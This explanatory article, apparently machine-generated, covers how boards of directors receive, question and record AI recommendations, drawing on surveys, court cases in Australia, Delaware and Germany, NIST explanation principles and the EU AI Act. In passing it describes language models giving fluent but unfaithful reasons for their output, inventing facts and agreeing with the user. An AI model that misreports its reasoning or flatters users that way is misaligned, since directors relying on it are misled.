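# Explaining and auditing AI recommendations to company boards

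## How AI advice reaches company boards

A company's board of directors makes the company's largest decisions, such as whether to buy another business, whom to appoint as chief executive and how much to borrow. Directors now make some of these decisions with help from artificial intelligence (AI), which may supply a forecast, a score, a summary, an answer to a question or a proposed vote. An AI recommendation is any such output that bears on a board decision. Explaining a recommendation means telling the directors why the system produced it. Auditing it means letting an outsider establish later how the system arrived at it and what the directors did with it. Both matter because directors remain personally answerable for their decisions, whatever advice they took.

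### How a board decides

The boards of large listed companies in Britain and the United States combine executive directors, who run the business day to day, with non-executive directors, who do not. The non-executives usually have other work, meet several times a year, and judge managers' proposals largely on information from those managers, who know the business far better than they do. According to Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, the rules for boards developed around these limits. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, but this part of the account is uncontroversial.

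Managers write a proposal for the board, with figures and a recommendation. The company secretary, the officer who prepares board meetings and keeps their records, gathers these papers into a board pack and sends it to the directors some days before the meeting. KPMG's (2024) outline of the British guidance for boards lists gathering information among the secretary's tasks. Most directors read the pack in a board portal, a secure application for board documents. In Nasdaq's *Global Governance Pulse* (2026), a survey of 701 directors, executives and governance staff, only 7% had a board without one.

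At the meeting, the managers present their case, the directors question them, and the chair brings the discussion to a decision. The secretary writes the minutes, which record what the board decided and, usually briefly, why. The secretary deliberately leaves out most of what people said. Nail reports in *AI takes first tentative steps into FTSE 100 UK Boardrooms* that one respondent to a poll by the GC100, an association of senior lawyers and company secretaries at Britain's 100 largest listed companies, said that "minutes are not and should not be verbatim records of meetings."

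In Nasdaq's survey, 78% of directors saw room for improvement in their board papers, 39% wanted an executive summary in each section, and 37% wanted the papers earlier. Software that shortens documents in seconds addresses both requests, which partly explains why summarising is among the first things boards do with AI.

In an invented example, a manufacturer's board must decide whether to buy a rival for €40 million. The finance team has a predictive model, a program that estimates an outcome from data on past cases. It gives a 68% chance that the purchase will earn the required return, the minimum yearly gain the board demands on its investments. The pack for the meeting runs to 400 pages, which would take a director more than thirteen hours to read at two minutes a page. The directors therefore also receive a summary from a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and writes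 summaries, answers and recommendations. The summary ends with a recommendation to approve the purchase.

### Four routes into the boardroom

The 68% reaches the directors in a management paper, perhaps in a table beside last year's sales. They cannot tell from the printed percentage that a model produced it, which past deals the model learned from, or what assumptions the finance team entered. The directors do not operate the model, and the managers who do may also want the purchase.

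AI-written prose can reach boards the same way. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom*, a briefing from a Canadian law firm, cites a Nasdaq study of May 2026 in which the most common uses of AI in board work were drafting executive summaries (67%), summarising documents (65%) and developing presentations (45%). These percentages are presumably of the respondents who used AI for board work, since only 10% did. Respondents to Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) commented that some of the AI use they knew about was by managers and governance staff preparing papers, not by directors. The practice looked rare in the British poll that Nail reports, where 92% of those who answered did not use an outside supplier's AI to prepare board packs.

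A second route is a summary of the whole pack, which carries a different risk because directors may read it instead of the papers. If it leaves out a lawsuit against the rival, a director who reads only the summary has no way to notice. The secretary's office may produce one summary for everybody, or each director may generate a private one, in which case directors will have read different accounts of the same deal. Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026), in *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, found that 40% of the AI users in their sample used it to pre-read or summarise board papers. OnBoard (2026), a seller of board software, reports 54% among directors who use AI. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) describes a survey by the Diligent Institute and the publication Corporate Board Member in which the figure was roughly 30% of all participating directors.

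In the manufacturer's case, the summary also repeats the 68% estimate that appears in the finance paper. A director who reads both could easily mistake this single estimate for two systems agreeing.

Directors also consult AI systems directly. About 45% of the directors in the survey that Nolen describes had used generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, to prepare for discussions or to compare their company with others. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI system to argue against every deal, and that a chief executive has one play an activist investor, a shareholder who presses management to change course. The manufacturer's directors could do the same with the €40 million purchase. The answers would depend on how they worded the request and which documents they supplied, so two directors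 could easily get opposite advice.

Much of directors' AI use happens on tools the company doesn't control. In the Diligent survey, described in Morrison's note *AI*, 49% of directors reported using public or consumer tools for board work, compared with 37% for systems the company provides and 24% for AI inside the board portal. Yet 96% said they knew of no case of anyone entering board materials into an unapproved tool. These answers can all be true if directors ask public chatbots only general questions and summarize the board pack only inside the portal. Directors may also be reluctant to report colleagues or themselves. When Lang and colleagues asked board members in Norway directly about sharing data with AI tools, 18% of those who answered said they actively shared financial information and 17% said they shared strategic information.

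The fourth route is a standing boardroom agent, an AI system that keeps its access to the board's papers between meetings and routinely supports the board. Lloyds Banking Group is the best-known case. According to Birchall, in April 2026 it became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge such a system, after a report in *The Times*. Board Intelligence supplied the system, which executives and directors use to review confidential material, prepare for meetings and check their reasoning for bias. Quinn adds in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First* that the supplier trained it on tasks including financial analysis and acquisitions, and that it runs in a controlled environment with strict limits on access.

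Lloyds describes its use of AI more modestly than the headlines do. The bank's corporate governance director told Retail Banker International that it was "trialling" AI tools to prepare better for discussions. For now, the system mainly helps executives before meetings and has no vote. Pippa Begg, the head of Board Intelligence, expects a later version to interrupt directors during a meeting when they seem to be making a mistake, though she calls a formal vote for AI a "dangerous leap". A few organisations had already given AI a role on their boards. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* describes Aiden Insight, a non-voting AI observer that the Abu Dhabi company International Holding Company appointed to its board in early 2024. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has since given a system called SKAI a vote.

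### How common AI advice is

Published figures for boards' use of AI range from 8% to 92%. The table compares six surveys, including PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), which draws on the firm's yearly poll of directors.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | 531 directors, executives and board staff, to June 2026 | 92% of the directors had used AI for board work in six months | Board software |
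| Nolen | 104 directors of US public companies, published June 2026 | 82% had used generative AI for board work in six months | Board software (Diligent); publishing |
| Lang and colleagues | 777 Norwegian board members, January–February 2026 | 73% of those who answered the question used AI in board work at least experimentally | Business school; board software (Orgbrain) |
| PwC | About 600 directors of US public companies, published August 2026 | 40% used AI in their oversight role | Audit and consulting |
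| Deloitte | Mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers, March–April 2026 | 71% of the 73 answering for public companies did not know whether the board had used AI for its meetings | Audit and consulting; professional association |
| Nasdaq | 701 people, 73% of them board members, November–December 2025 | 8% said their board used an approved AI tool; 46% said it was evaluating tools | Board software, among other services |

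Much of the spread in these figures arises because the researchers asked different people different questions. The high figures come from directors describing their own habits. Deloitte and its partner, the Society for Corporate Governance, asked the people who organise the meetings, and a company secretary would not see a director consulting a chatbot at home. So 82% of directors may use AI even though 71% of secretaries and lawyers don't know whether they do. Nasdaq asked a narrower question. Its respondents could answer that the board used approved tools, was evaluating tools or had no plans, or that they were unsure, and none of those options fits a director who quietly uses a private account.

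Selection bias inflates some of the figures. Lang and colleagues distributed their questionnaire to Orgbrain customers, to members of directors' associations and through LinkedIn, and participation was voluntary. More than half of the respondents used AI every day. Lang and colleagues call their adoption figures an upper bound. OnBoard also has a commercial interest in its findings. It sells secure board software, so it benefits from news that directors use AI everywhere and without rules, and it follows its findings and recommendations with a section presenting its own product as the secure tool boards need.

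Nolen and PwC still differ by 42 points, although both report on directors of US public companies in the same summer. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, since a random sample of 104 people would usually give a result within about seven or eight points of the true figure. Wording probably explains part of it. A director who looks up an unfamiliar technical term has used AI for "board work" but might not count that as use in an "oversight role". The rise over time is also uncertain. Nolen compares the 82% with 66% in September 2025, but the Diligent Institute published 66% as the share of boards, not individual directors, that use AI in the boardroom. If that is the same 66%, some of the apparent rise comes from comparing directors with boards. The institute also found that only 3% had fully integrated AI into risk oversight and strategic decisions.

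Surveys suggest that between two in five and four in five directors of American public companies now use AI in some part of their board work, mostly to prepare, though few boards have formally adopted it. The surveys contain much less information about forecasts in management papers, such as the manufacturer's 68%, because they focus on tools that directors and board staff use themselves.

The survey findings on controls are more consistent. Deloitte found that 51% of the 72 public companies that answered its question had no policy, guidance or other governance practice for directors' use of AI. Only 8%, about six companies, expected a person to review AI output, validate its sources or check its accuracy. Nolen reports that 54% of directors had no guidance on their use of AI, and in Norway 57% of respondents had no formal guidelines. These samples are small or self-selected, but the 8% figure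 would have to be far too low for human checks of AI output to be normal practice.

### Explanation, audit trail and reliance

An explanation is information about why an AI system produced a particular output. Suppose the finance director says that the model arrived at 68% because the rival has high profit margins. This explanation is plausible, but it is faithful only if the estimate depended mainly on the margins. If it depended mainly on an assumption about interest rates, the directors will spend the meeting asking about the wrong factor. The language model's explanations can be unfaithful too, because it can produce fluent reasons for its recommendation whether or not those reasons had any part in producing it.

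An audit trail is a time-ordered record that shows an outsider how a recommendation was produced and how people used it. For the purchase, an investigator could use it two years later to find out which data went into the model, which documents the language model received, whether anyone edited the summary, and what the directors saw. Ordinary minutes rarely record this much detail. A company can also keep a perfect log of a calculation that no director understands, or give directors a clear explanation at the meeting and keep no record of it.

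The remaining terms describe what people do with advice. Overreliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong, as when the manufacturer's board follows the recommendation to approve although page 312 of the pack contains a reason to refuse. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 35% of directors named overreliance that weakens human judgement among their three main worries about AI, while 69% named cybersecurity, data and intellectual property. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right, as the board would if it dismissed a sound warning because it came from a machine. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a board cannot achieve it just by raising or lowering its overall trust in AI.

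These are hard to tell apart in a real case because nobody knows at the time of the vote whether the advice is right, and a single outcome can't settle it afterwards. A 68% chance of success leaves a 32% chance of failure, so if the manufacturer buys the rival and the purchase disappoints, the forecast may still have been good, and the board may have been right to use it. Judging the model requires checking, over many forecasts, whether about 68 in every 100 deals with that score succeeded. Whether the board acted well depends on what information the directors had and what they did to test it.

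## What the law asks of directors who rely on AI

Company law judges directors mostly by how they reach a decision. If they are sued over a failed acquisition, the court looks at what they knew, what they asked and whom they relied on, and it usually leaves the commercial judgement alone. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) points out that Australia has no specific legal rules for directors who use AI to digest their papers, so a court there would apply directors' ordinary duties. In March 2026, a judge in a case about casinos became the first in Australia to discuss how those duties might apply to this use of AI.

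### Star Entertainment: two executives liable, seven directors cleared

In December 2022, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's company regulator, sued eleven directors and executives of Star Entertainment Group, a casino operator. According to *Section 180 in action*, an account of the judgment by the law firm Mallesons, the case had two strands. The first was Star's dealings with junket operators, businesses that bring high-spending gamblers to casinos, and especially with Suncity, whose conduct had prompted warnings. The second was customers' use of China UnionPay bank cards to gamble. The payments were presented as hotel and entertainment expenses, and Star misled its bank about this. ASIC relied only on section 180(1) of the Corporations Act, which requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position.

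Two executives settled before trial. Justice Michael Lee decided the claims against the remaining defendants in ASIC v Bekier on 5 March 2026. He found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duty. He dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors (ASIC, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026). In June he imposed penalties of A$700,000 on Bekier and A$400,000 on Martin and disqualified them for six and seven years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026). Both executives are appealing, while ASIC has accepted the result for the non-executives.

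The executives lost because they had the information and kept it from the board. Furness, Jones and colleagues (2026) explain in *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* that the documents showed Bekier knew of serious risks and neither acted on them nor told the directors. He invoked the business judgment rule, which protects directors who make an honest, informed decision that turns out badly. The defence failed because Bekier had never considered the question and so had made no decision for the rule to protect. Martin, who was also the company secretary, argued that she mostly attended board meetings to take minutes. Justice Lee held that her duty covered all her work for the company and that telling the chief executive alone did not satisfy it. A company secretary who knew that an AI summary had left out a lawsuit would have trouble defending herself on the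 ground that somebody else chose the software.

Justice Lee judged the non-executives by the settled rule that directors may rely on managers' information and advice without verifying it, unless they know, or with ordinary care should know, facts that make reliance unsafe. Some of the warnings at Star had reached the board packs, but in appendices or in toned-down form, and ASIC could not show that what the directors received should have made them suspicious. ASIC also argued in the same proceedings that the executives had failed to inform the board, which made its case against the non-executives harder. HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) says a complete win was therefore unlikely from the start.

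The decision to clear the non-executive directors offers other boards limited comfort. None of them testified, so Justice Lee had to work from minutes, emails and other documents. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026), he wrote that clearing them did not endorse how the board had worked, and he linked the result to how ASIC had framed its claims. The outcome might have been different if ASIC had framed its claims better, or if a warning had appeared on page 3 of the board pack instead of in an appendix.

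### Overloaded boards and "controlled and transparent" AI

AI came into the case through the board packs, which ran to hundreds of pages. On at least one occasion, important papers arrived only moments before the day's meetings. The non-executives argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read everything, and Justice Lee had some sympathy. The Governance Institute of Australia's *What the Star litigation means for directors* reports him observing that no rational person could properly evaluate every page in the time available, so directors read what looks important and assume that managers will flag anything alarming. In his view, the packs had grown partly because including everything protects the people who write them. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' article *AI and board reporting* quotes his description of the modern pack as "an electronic publishing project".

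He still rejected the argument, because a board can control what it receives. It can ask for a shorter pack or ask to get it earlier, and the chair has a particular responsibility to ensure directors have enough information and time. The same applies to the manufacturer's directors and their 400 pages. If they cannot read the pack before the vote, the remedy Justice Lee had in mind is to send it back or postpone the vote. Shortening it with a language model doesn't solve the problem, since he said directors should get papers they can digest without AI.

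Justice Lee nevertheless saw nothing inherently objectionable in directors getting help from AI, and he accepted that it might relieve part of the overload. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, endorsed his conditions in a lecture in May 2026. Bell (2026), in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Justice Lee as saying that "any use of AI should be controlled and transparent", and that boards would be prudent to adopt formal policies instead of tolerating "shadow" use. According to Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, managers should disclose how they used AI to prepare the papers, and directors should disclose how they used it to digest them. Justice Lee worried that private reliance on AI summaries would become normal without any agreed policy, and the surveys of American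 and Norwegian directors suggest that this has already happened on many boards.

These remarks do not bind later courts, because nobody's liability in the case depended on whether a director had used AI. Lawyers call such remarks obiter dicta. They still matter in practice because there is so little else to cite, and because the regulator, ASIC, has taken a similar line. Bell notes that ASIC's chair told directors that same month that every board needs to discuss AI use and settle its policies. He also notes that ASIC's corporate plan for 2025–26 lists poor use of AI among its enforcement targets.

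Law firms disagree about how much the remarks permit. Sharry and colleagues, of Clayton Utz, list uses they consider acceptable, from spotting irregularities in financial reports to drafting questions for managers. Maddocks concludes that directors still have "no clear pathway" to using AI in their duties, a more pessimistic view than Justice Lee's own words suggest. The two firms agree that a director who relies only on an AI summary runs a serious risk, and the case gives another reason to think so. Furness and colleagues report that Justice Lee sometimes treated people as knowing a document's contents, or at least as having a duty to read it, simply because they had been sent it. On that reasoning, a director of the manufacturer who received the full document but opened only the summary could still be treated as knowing what page 312 says, or as having had a duty to read it.

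### The older duty to read and understand

The firmer authority is the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), on which Justice Lee drew. The case concerned the Centro property groups, one of which had issued an annual report that classed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. The directors had approved the accounts. Justice John Middleton described the directors as "intelligent, experienced and conscientious people" and noted that nobody doubted their honesty, but he found that every one of them had breached the duty of care.

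The directors could have caught these errors without an accountant's training. They knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees, and a careful reading would have shown that the accounts did not match. Justice Middleton said that directors need not have "infinite knowledge or ability" and may leave the preparation of accounts to others. But they must read the accounts, understand them, compare them with what they already know about the company, and ask about anything that doesn't fit.

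The directors in Healey fared worse than those in Bekier mainly because they already knew the facts that contradicted the accounts. The law also required them to approve the accounts personally. No statute requires directors to approve an AI summary of a takeover, so Healey does not govern one directly, but directors can easily use the same method of comparing the document with what they already know. Suppose one of the manufacturer's directors has heard that the rival's largest customer is leaving, then reads in the summary that the rival's revenue is secure. The director should ask about the discrepancy, and needs no knowledge of language models to notice it.

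### When the adviser is not a person

Most systems of company law give directors some protection when they rely on advice, but these protections are poorly suited to AI. In Australia, section 189 of the Corporations Act presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable if the advice came from a suitable employee, professional adviser, expert, fellow director or committee. The director must also have relied on it in good faith and "after making an independent assessment". Bell points out that the expert has to be a person, so a chatbot does not qualify. When a human expert has used AI, the director may need grounds to believe that the expert can use it competently. Bell also asks how a director could independently assess advice if nobody can know the data or reasoning behind it.

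A director who loses the presumption can still avoid liability, but the court then decides whether the reliance was reasonable without a presumption in the director's favour. Bell suggests that boards require managers to state whether they used AI in a report or recommendation, how they obtained and verified the output, and whether they consider it reliable. The manufacturer's finance director would then have to vouch for the 68% and tell the board that a model produced it.

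Some scholars see a duty to use AI. Bell cites Patrick O'Malley, who argues that protection for business judgements will increasingly depend on whether directors used the AI tools available to them, for instance to value an acquisition target. Andrew Godwin and Florian Möslein make related arguments. Bell accepts that consulting AI may sometimes help directors to defend a decision, especially one involving large volumes of data. But he thinks a duty to search everything available goes too far, because boards work under time pressure and the law requires only that they have enough reliable information. That seems right for now, since a duty to consult a tool makes little sense until somebody has shown that the tool improves decisions of that kind.

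### Delaware: the report and the person who presents it

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder can overcome this presumption by proving that the directors were grossly negligent in how they informed themselves. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that the rule rests on the assumption that a board's decisions come from human judgement, which AI has made doubtful.

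The classic example is Smith v. Van Gorkom, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. The directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours. They heard a twenty-minute presentation from the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and had no valuation study. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was within the range of a fair price, but his calculations had tested whether a buyer could finance a purchase with borrowed money, not what the company was worth. The directors never asked where the figure came from, and the court held them grossly negligent even though $55 was well above the market price.

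The manufacturer's 68% could mislead a board in much the same way. If the finance team built the model to predict whether a deal will earn its required return at an assumed price, the output does not show whether €40 million is a fair price. The directors would learn this only by asking what the model estimates.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on information, opinions or reports from its officers, employees and board committees. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), the protection extends to outside experts if the directors believe that the matter is within the expert's competence and the expert was selected with reasonable care. Uebler (2010) notes that directors particularly need expert help when they value a company.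 In Van Gorkom, the court refused the protection because good-faith reliance under the statute does not include blind reliance.

An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, sets out the argument that AI falls outside this protection. The statute assumes human expertise and accountability, and an AI system is not a "person" who can exercise professional judgement or bear legal responsibility. The board therefore has to rely on the people who use the system and validate its output. The National Law Review raises the same issue about California, where the equivalent statute covers only reports from specified kinds of persons.

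The wording of section 141(e) weakens the argument, however. It covers reports that officers and employees present, and sets no condition on the tools they used. If the finance director presents the 68% as part of her report, the directors are relying on an officer, and what matters is whether they do so in good faith. The argument is stronger against a chatbot that a director consults at home, because nobody at the company has presented the answer or taken responsibility for it. A lawyer might also try to bring an AI output under "the records of the corporation", since that part of the section does not mention a person. That would be a bold argument, because it would let a company turn any unverified output into protected advice by saving it in its files.

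Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, asks more broadly whether an AI system is "just another expert" that helps a board to prepare, and whether the law should let boards delegate to a system they do not understand. Delaware's courts have had little chance to answer these questions. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided even a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risks, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Directors also face less financial risk than those in Van Gorkom did, because Delaware companies may now adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care.

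### Germany's plausibility check

German law gives the most detailed test for relying on an expert. It comes from the ISION judgment of September 2011, which concerned board members who had followed a law firm's mistaken advice about issuing shares. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a board member who lacks the necessary expertise can escape blame for such a mistake only if he or she chooses an independent adviser qualified for the question, gives that adviser a full account of the company's circumstances and the necessary documents, and then carefully checks whether the advice is plausible.

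ISION concerned legal advice from humans, and applying it to AI is an extrapolation. The first three conditions translate fairly directly.

| Condition | With a law firm | With the manufacturer's AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | The board discloses all relevant facts and documents | The language model received the whole pack, with appendices; the predictive model received current figures |
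| Independence | The lawyers reach their own view and have no stake in the answer | Someone who is not promoting the purchase chose or checked the assumptions and the wording of the request |
| Qualification | The lawyers know the relevant field | The predictive model has a tested record on comparable deals |

Each condition could fail without anyone noticing. A language model can write a confident summary of 400 pages after receiving only 250 of them. A predictive model trained on small domestic purchases may have no useful track record on a €40 million deal, just as a good divorce lawyer may know nothing about issuing shares.

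The plausibility check is harder to transfer to AI. In a judgment of April 2015, the same court explained that a director can make this check without redoing the legal analysis. The director checks whether, judging by the content of the advice, the adviser had and considered all the necessary information, and whether the advice answers the questions a layperson would ask without contradicting itself or raising new ones.

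A bare "68%" cannot pass this check because it gives directors nothing to examine. They would need at least the main assumptions, the kind of past deals the model was trained on, and the factors that moved the estimate most. They could then ask whether the forecast assumes the same lower interest rates as the finance paper, or whether it accounts for the lawsuit. The language model's recommendation looks easier to check because it comes with reasons. A director could compare those reasons with the papers they cite and look for contradictions, such as a claim that sales are stable when a table shows them falling.

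Even then, the check tests only whether the stated reasons make sense, not whether they are faithful. This is usually acceptable for a lawyer's written opinion, because the lawyer is professionally liable for the reasoning and can answer questions about it. A language model has no such liability, so a German court might expect a qualified person to review the output first and the directors to run their plausibility check on that person's opinion. This would resemble the Delaware solution of relying on the humans who validated the output.

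Evidence is also unusually important under German law. When a company sues a member of its management board, section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the member to prove that he or she acted with proper care. A director who questioned the 68% but can't prove it is in a weak position.

### Could an AI system be a director itself?

South Africa's King V, a code of good governance published in October 2025, makes a company's governing body responsible for technology, including AI. The code is not a statute. The country's Companies Act separately lets directors rely on employees, professional advisers and committees, so the problem that an AI system is not a person arises there too. Both assume that the governing body consists of humans who use AI, which some scholars question.

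A fiduciary must by law act loyally and carefully for another's benefit, as directors must for their company. Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) proposes letting AI systems serve as independent directors alongside human ones, with duties of their own. The idea is attractive because non-executive directors depend on managers for information. The International Bar Association describes how AI could reduce this dependence by letting directors analyse public disclosures, market information and past board papers for themselves. Martin Petrin, whom Bell quotes, goes much further and predicts that a single AI system will eventually replace both the board and the managers.

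Li's proposal would need new legislation in Australia, where a director must be an individual of at least 18, and in Delaware, where a director must be a natural person. Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche object that such proposals compare real, flawed directors with a perfect technology that does not exist, an error they call the "tech nirvana fallacy."

Accountability is the more serious obstacle. The penalties in Bekier took money from two people and barred them from their profession. An AI system has no money or career to lose, so somebody else would have to answer for its breaches, perhaps the developer or the company that deployed it. If the company paid, its shareholders would in effect be compensating themselves. Li's scheme would need a credible way to assign liability before it could protect anybody. A human board could also get the benefit the scheme promises, a source of analysis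 that managers do not control, by consulting the same system and keeping the responsibility, without a new kind of director.

An AI system's formal status can matter less than how much the board defers to it, though. Bell gives the example of Vital, an algorithm that the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced as a board member in 2014. Vital was an observer without a vote, but the managing director said the board had agreed not to approve any investment unless Vital corroborated the decision, which Bell sees as essentially a veto. That agreement gave Vital power comparable to the formal vote that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave its system.

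### The basis of the advice and the machinery behind it

None of these courts has asked directors to master an adviser's technique. Justice Middleton did not expect the Centro directors to prepare accounts, and the German court does not expect a layperson to redo a lawyer's analysis. The board in Van Gorkom failed because it never asked how the $55 price was set. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), Columbia Law School's forum on corporate law, applies the same approach to a Delaware board's oversight of AI and calls the court's inquiry "procedural rather than technological". On that view, judges would ask whether the directors made a sustained effort to understand the system's role and whether anyone validated and periodically reviewed it, but would not assess the algorithm itself.

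Bell asks for somewhat more, because he thinks directors need a close understanding of AI's limitations, including its tendency to invent facts and to agree with the user. But a director can understand when AI advice goes wrong without knowing how a neural network calculates. Bell's doubts about "independent assessment" are harder to dismiss. If nobody at the company can say what an output depended on, the directors cannot understand its basis, even if they take a course on machine learning.

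The jurisdictions differ more in how much checking they expect before anything looks wrong. Australian directors may accept a manager's advice without verifying it until something should make them suspicious. German board members must check that an expert's advice is plausible every time they want to rely on it. In Delaware, a shareholder has to prove gross negligence, and even then a clause in the company's charter may rule out damages.

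The safest course for the manufacturer's board under all three systems is to have the finance director present the 68% as her own advice and explain what the model estimates, which deals and assumptions it rests on, and who tested it. The directors should then question her about anything that conflicts with the board pack or with what they know of the rival. If she cannot answer, they have a reason not to rely on the number, and under the Australian rule they can no longer claim that nothing had made them suspicious.

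## What a full explanation and a full audit trail would contain

If the finance director presents the 68% as her own advice, she has to decide how much of the model to explain. A "full" explanation can mean an account of every step the system took to turn its inputs into an output, or one that gives a director enough information to test the advice before voting.

She can give both for a small model. If the finance team's model were a decision tree, which sorts deals through a series of yes-or-no questions, she could print it on one page and the board could trace the rival's path through it. A language model's computation is far too large for this. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word it writes. A director who checked one operation per second would need more than 6,000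 years to check the first word of the summary. The director would probably find no arithmetic mistakes, and still wouldn't know whether the model had overlooked the lawsuit.

Any usable account therefore leaves something out. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) write that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to its audience, while a brief one may be clear but incomplete. They compare this with a neuroscience professor who explains a finding in technical detail to a colleague and simplifies it for an undergraduate.

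### Five questions about the advice

Courts expect directors to understand the basis of advice, as in the German plausibility check, and an account of the second kind is enough for that. A director can test AI advice if somebody at the company can answer five questions about it. The table applies these questions to the manufacturer's purchase, and the answers for the estimate are invented.

| Question | The 68% estimate | The summary and recommendation |
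|---|---|---|
| What did somebody ask the system, and what material did it use? | The chance of earning the required return at a price of €40 million, based on past deals | The exact wording of the request, and a list of files showing whether the appendices went in |
| Which evidence moved the result? | The rival's profit margins raised it most | The pages that support each claim and the recommendation |
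| What would change it? | An interest rate one percentage point higher would lower it to 51% | Whether the model still recommends approval when somebody points out the lawsuit |
| How often has such advice been right? | Of 20 past deals with similar scores, 14 succeeded | How many important omissions staff found when they checked earlier summaries against the packs |
| What can the system not know? | Anything that has happened since its data ends | Anything that nobody wrote down, such as a large customer's plan to leave |

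A wrong answer to the first question makes the others almost useless. If somebody told the language model to "summarise the case for the purchase", they asked for a one-sided summary, but the directors can't know this unless they see the request.

The evidence that affected the estimate most is not always the evidence that could still change it. An interest rate close to its usual level may add little to the estimate, yet the estimate could fall sharply if rates rose. If the rival's margins had the largest effect but auditors have already confirmed them, the board would do better to spend its time on interest rates.

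A track record of 14 successes in 20 deals is a 70% success rate, which fits a forecast of 68%, but with so few deals the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Many manufacturers rarely buy other companies, so the finance director may have to admit that nobody knows how good the model is.

NIST's four principles cover much of the same material. *Explanation* requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its output or for the process behind it, but it sets no standard of quality, so a false or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. *Meaningful* adds that the intended audience must understand the explanation, and *Explanation accuracy* that it must be faithful. These two principles apply to every answer in the table.

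The fourth principle, *knowledge limits*, means that a system operates only under the conditions its designers intended and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird-identification program, which should give no answer for a picture of an apple or a photograph of a bird that is too blurred. The manufacturer's model could flag that a €40 million deal is far larger than any in its data. It could not flag a customer's private plan to leave, so a person has to answer that part of the fifth question.

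None of NIST's principles requires a track record. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, and their principles concern the explanation. The closest is the condition about confidence, but a system can be confident and wrong. A system could in principle explain every output clearly and faithfully and still be wrong half the time. A board that used only these principles as its checklist would not check how often the system has been right, which bears most directly on whether to believe the 68%.

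### What an outsider must be able to do with the audit trail

Regulators, shareholders' lawyers and other outsiders who use an audit trail may have reason to doubt the people who were in the room, so the trail has to be usable without relying on anyone's memory or goodwill.

The outsider must first be able to identify the exact files used, the wording of the request, the version and settings of each model, and the people who entered assumptions, edited the text and approved it. A product name isn't enough to identify a model, because suppliers often change the model behind it.

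The outsider must also be able to detect later changes. If the purchase fails, somebody may be tempted to add the missing lawsuit to the stored summary, and that edit can be hard to spot in an ordinary shared folder.

Next, the outsider should be able to reproduce the output, at least approximately. Given the same data and the same version, the predictive model should return 68% again. A language model usually chooses words partly at random, so its wording may change each time, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version the company used. An investigator could then run the request 20 times on the closest version available. If 19 of the runs recommend approval, the original recommendation was probably not due to chance. If only 11 do, the directors may have received a confidently worded recommendation that was close to random.

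Finally, the trail must show which version of the advice each director received, what the directors asked, what answers they got, and whether the board followed the recommendation. The AI system's logs usually stop at the output, so the company secretary has to supply most of this information. The trail should also preserve the explanation the directors received, even if it later turns out to be wrong, because they acted on it.

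### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act contains rules on both explanations and records, but its strictest rules cover only "high-risk" systems. These are AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for particular uses (Annex III). *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide from the publicly funded German project TRAIBER.NRW, gives recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and the justice system as examples of high-risk areas.

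The Act places different duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. The manufacturer is probably the provider of the predictive model, which its finance team built for the company's own use. If it licensed the language model from a supplier, it is probably only a deployer of that model.

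| Article | Who must act | Main duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically log events throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Make the output possible for deployers to interpret, and give them instructions that cover accuracy and limitations |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, stay alert to overreliance, and override or stop it |
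| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
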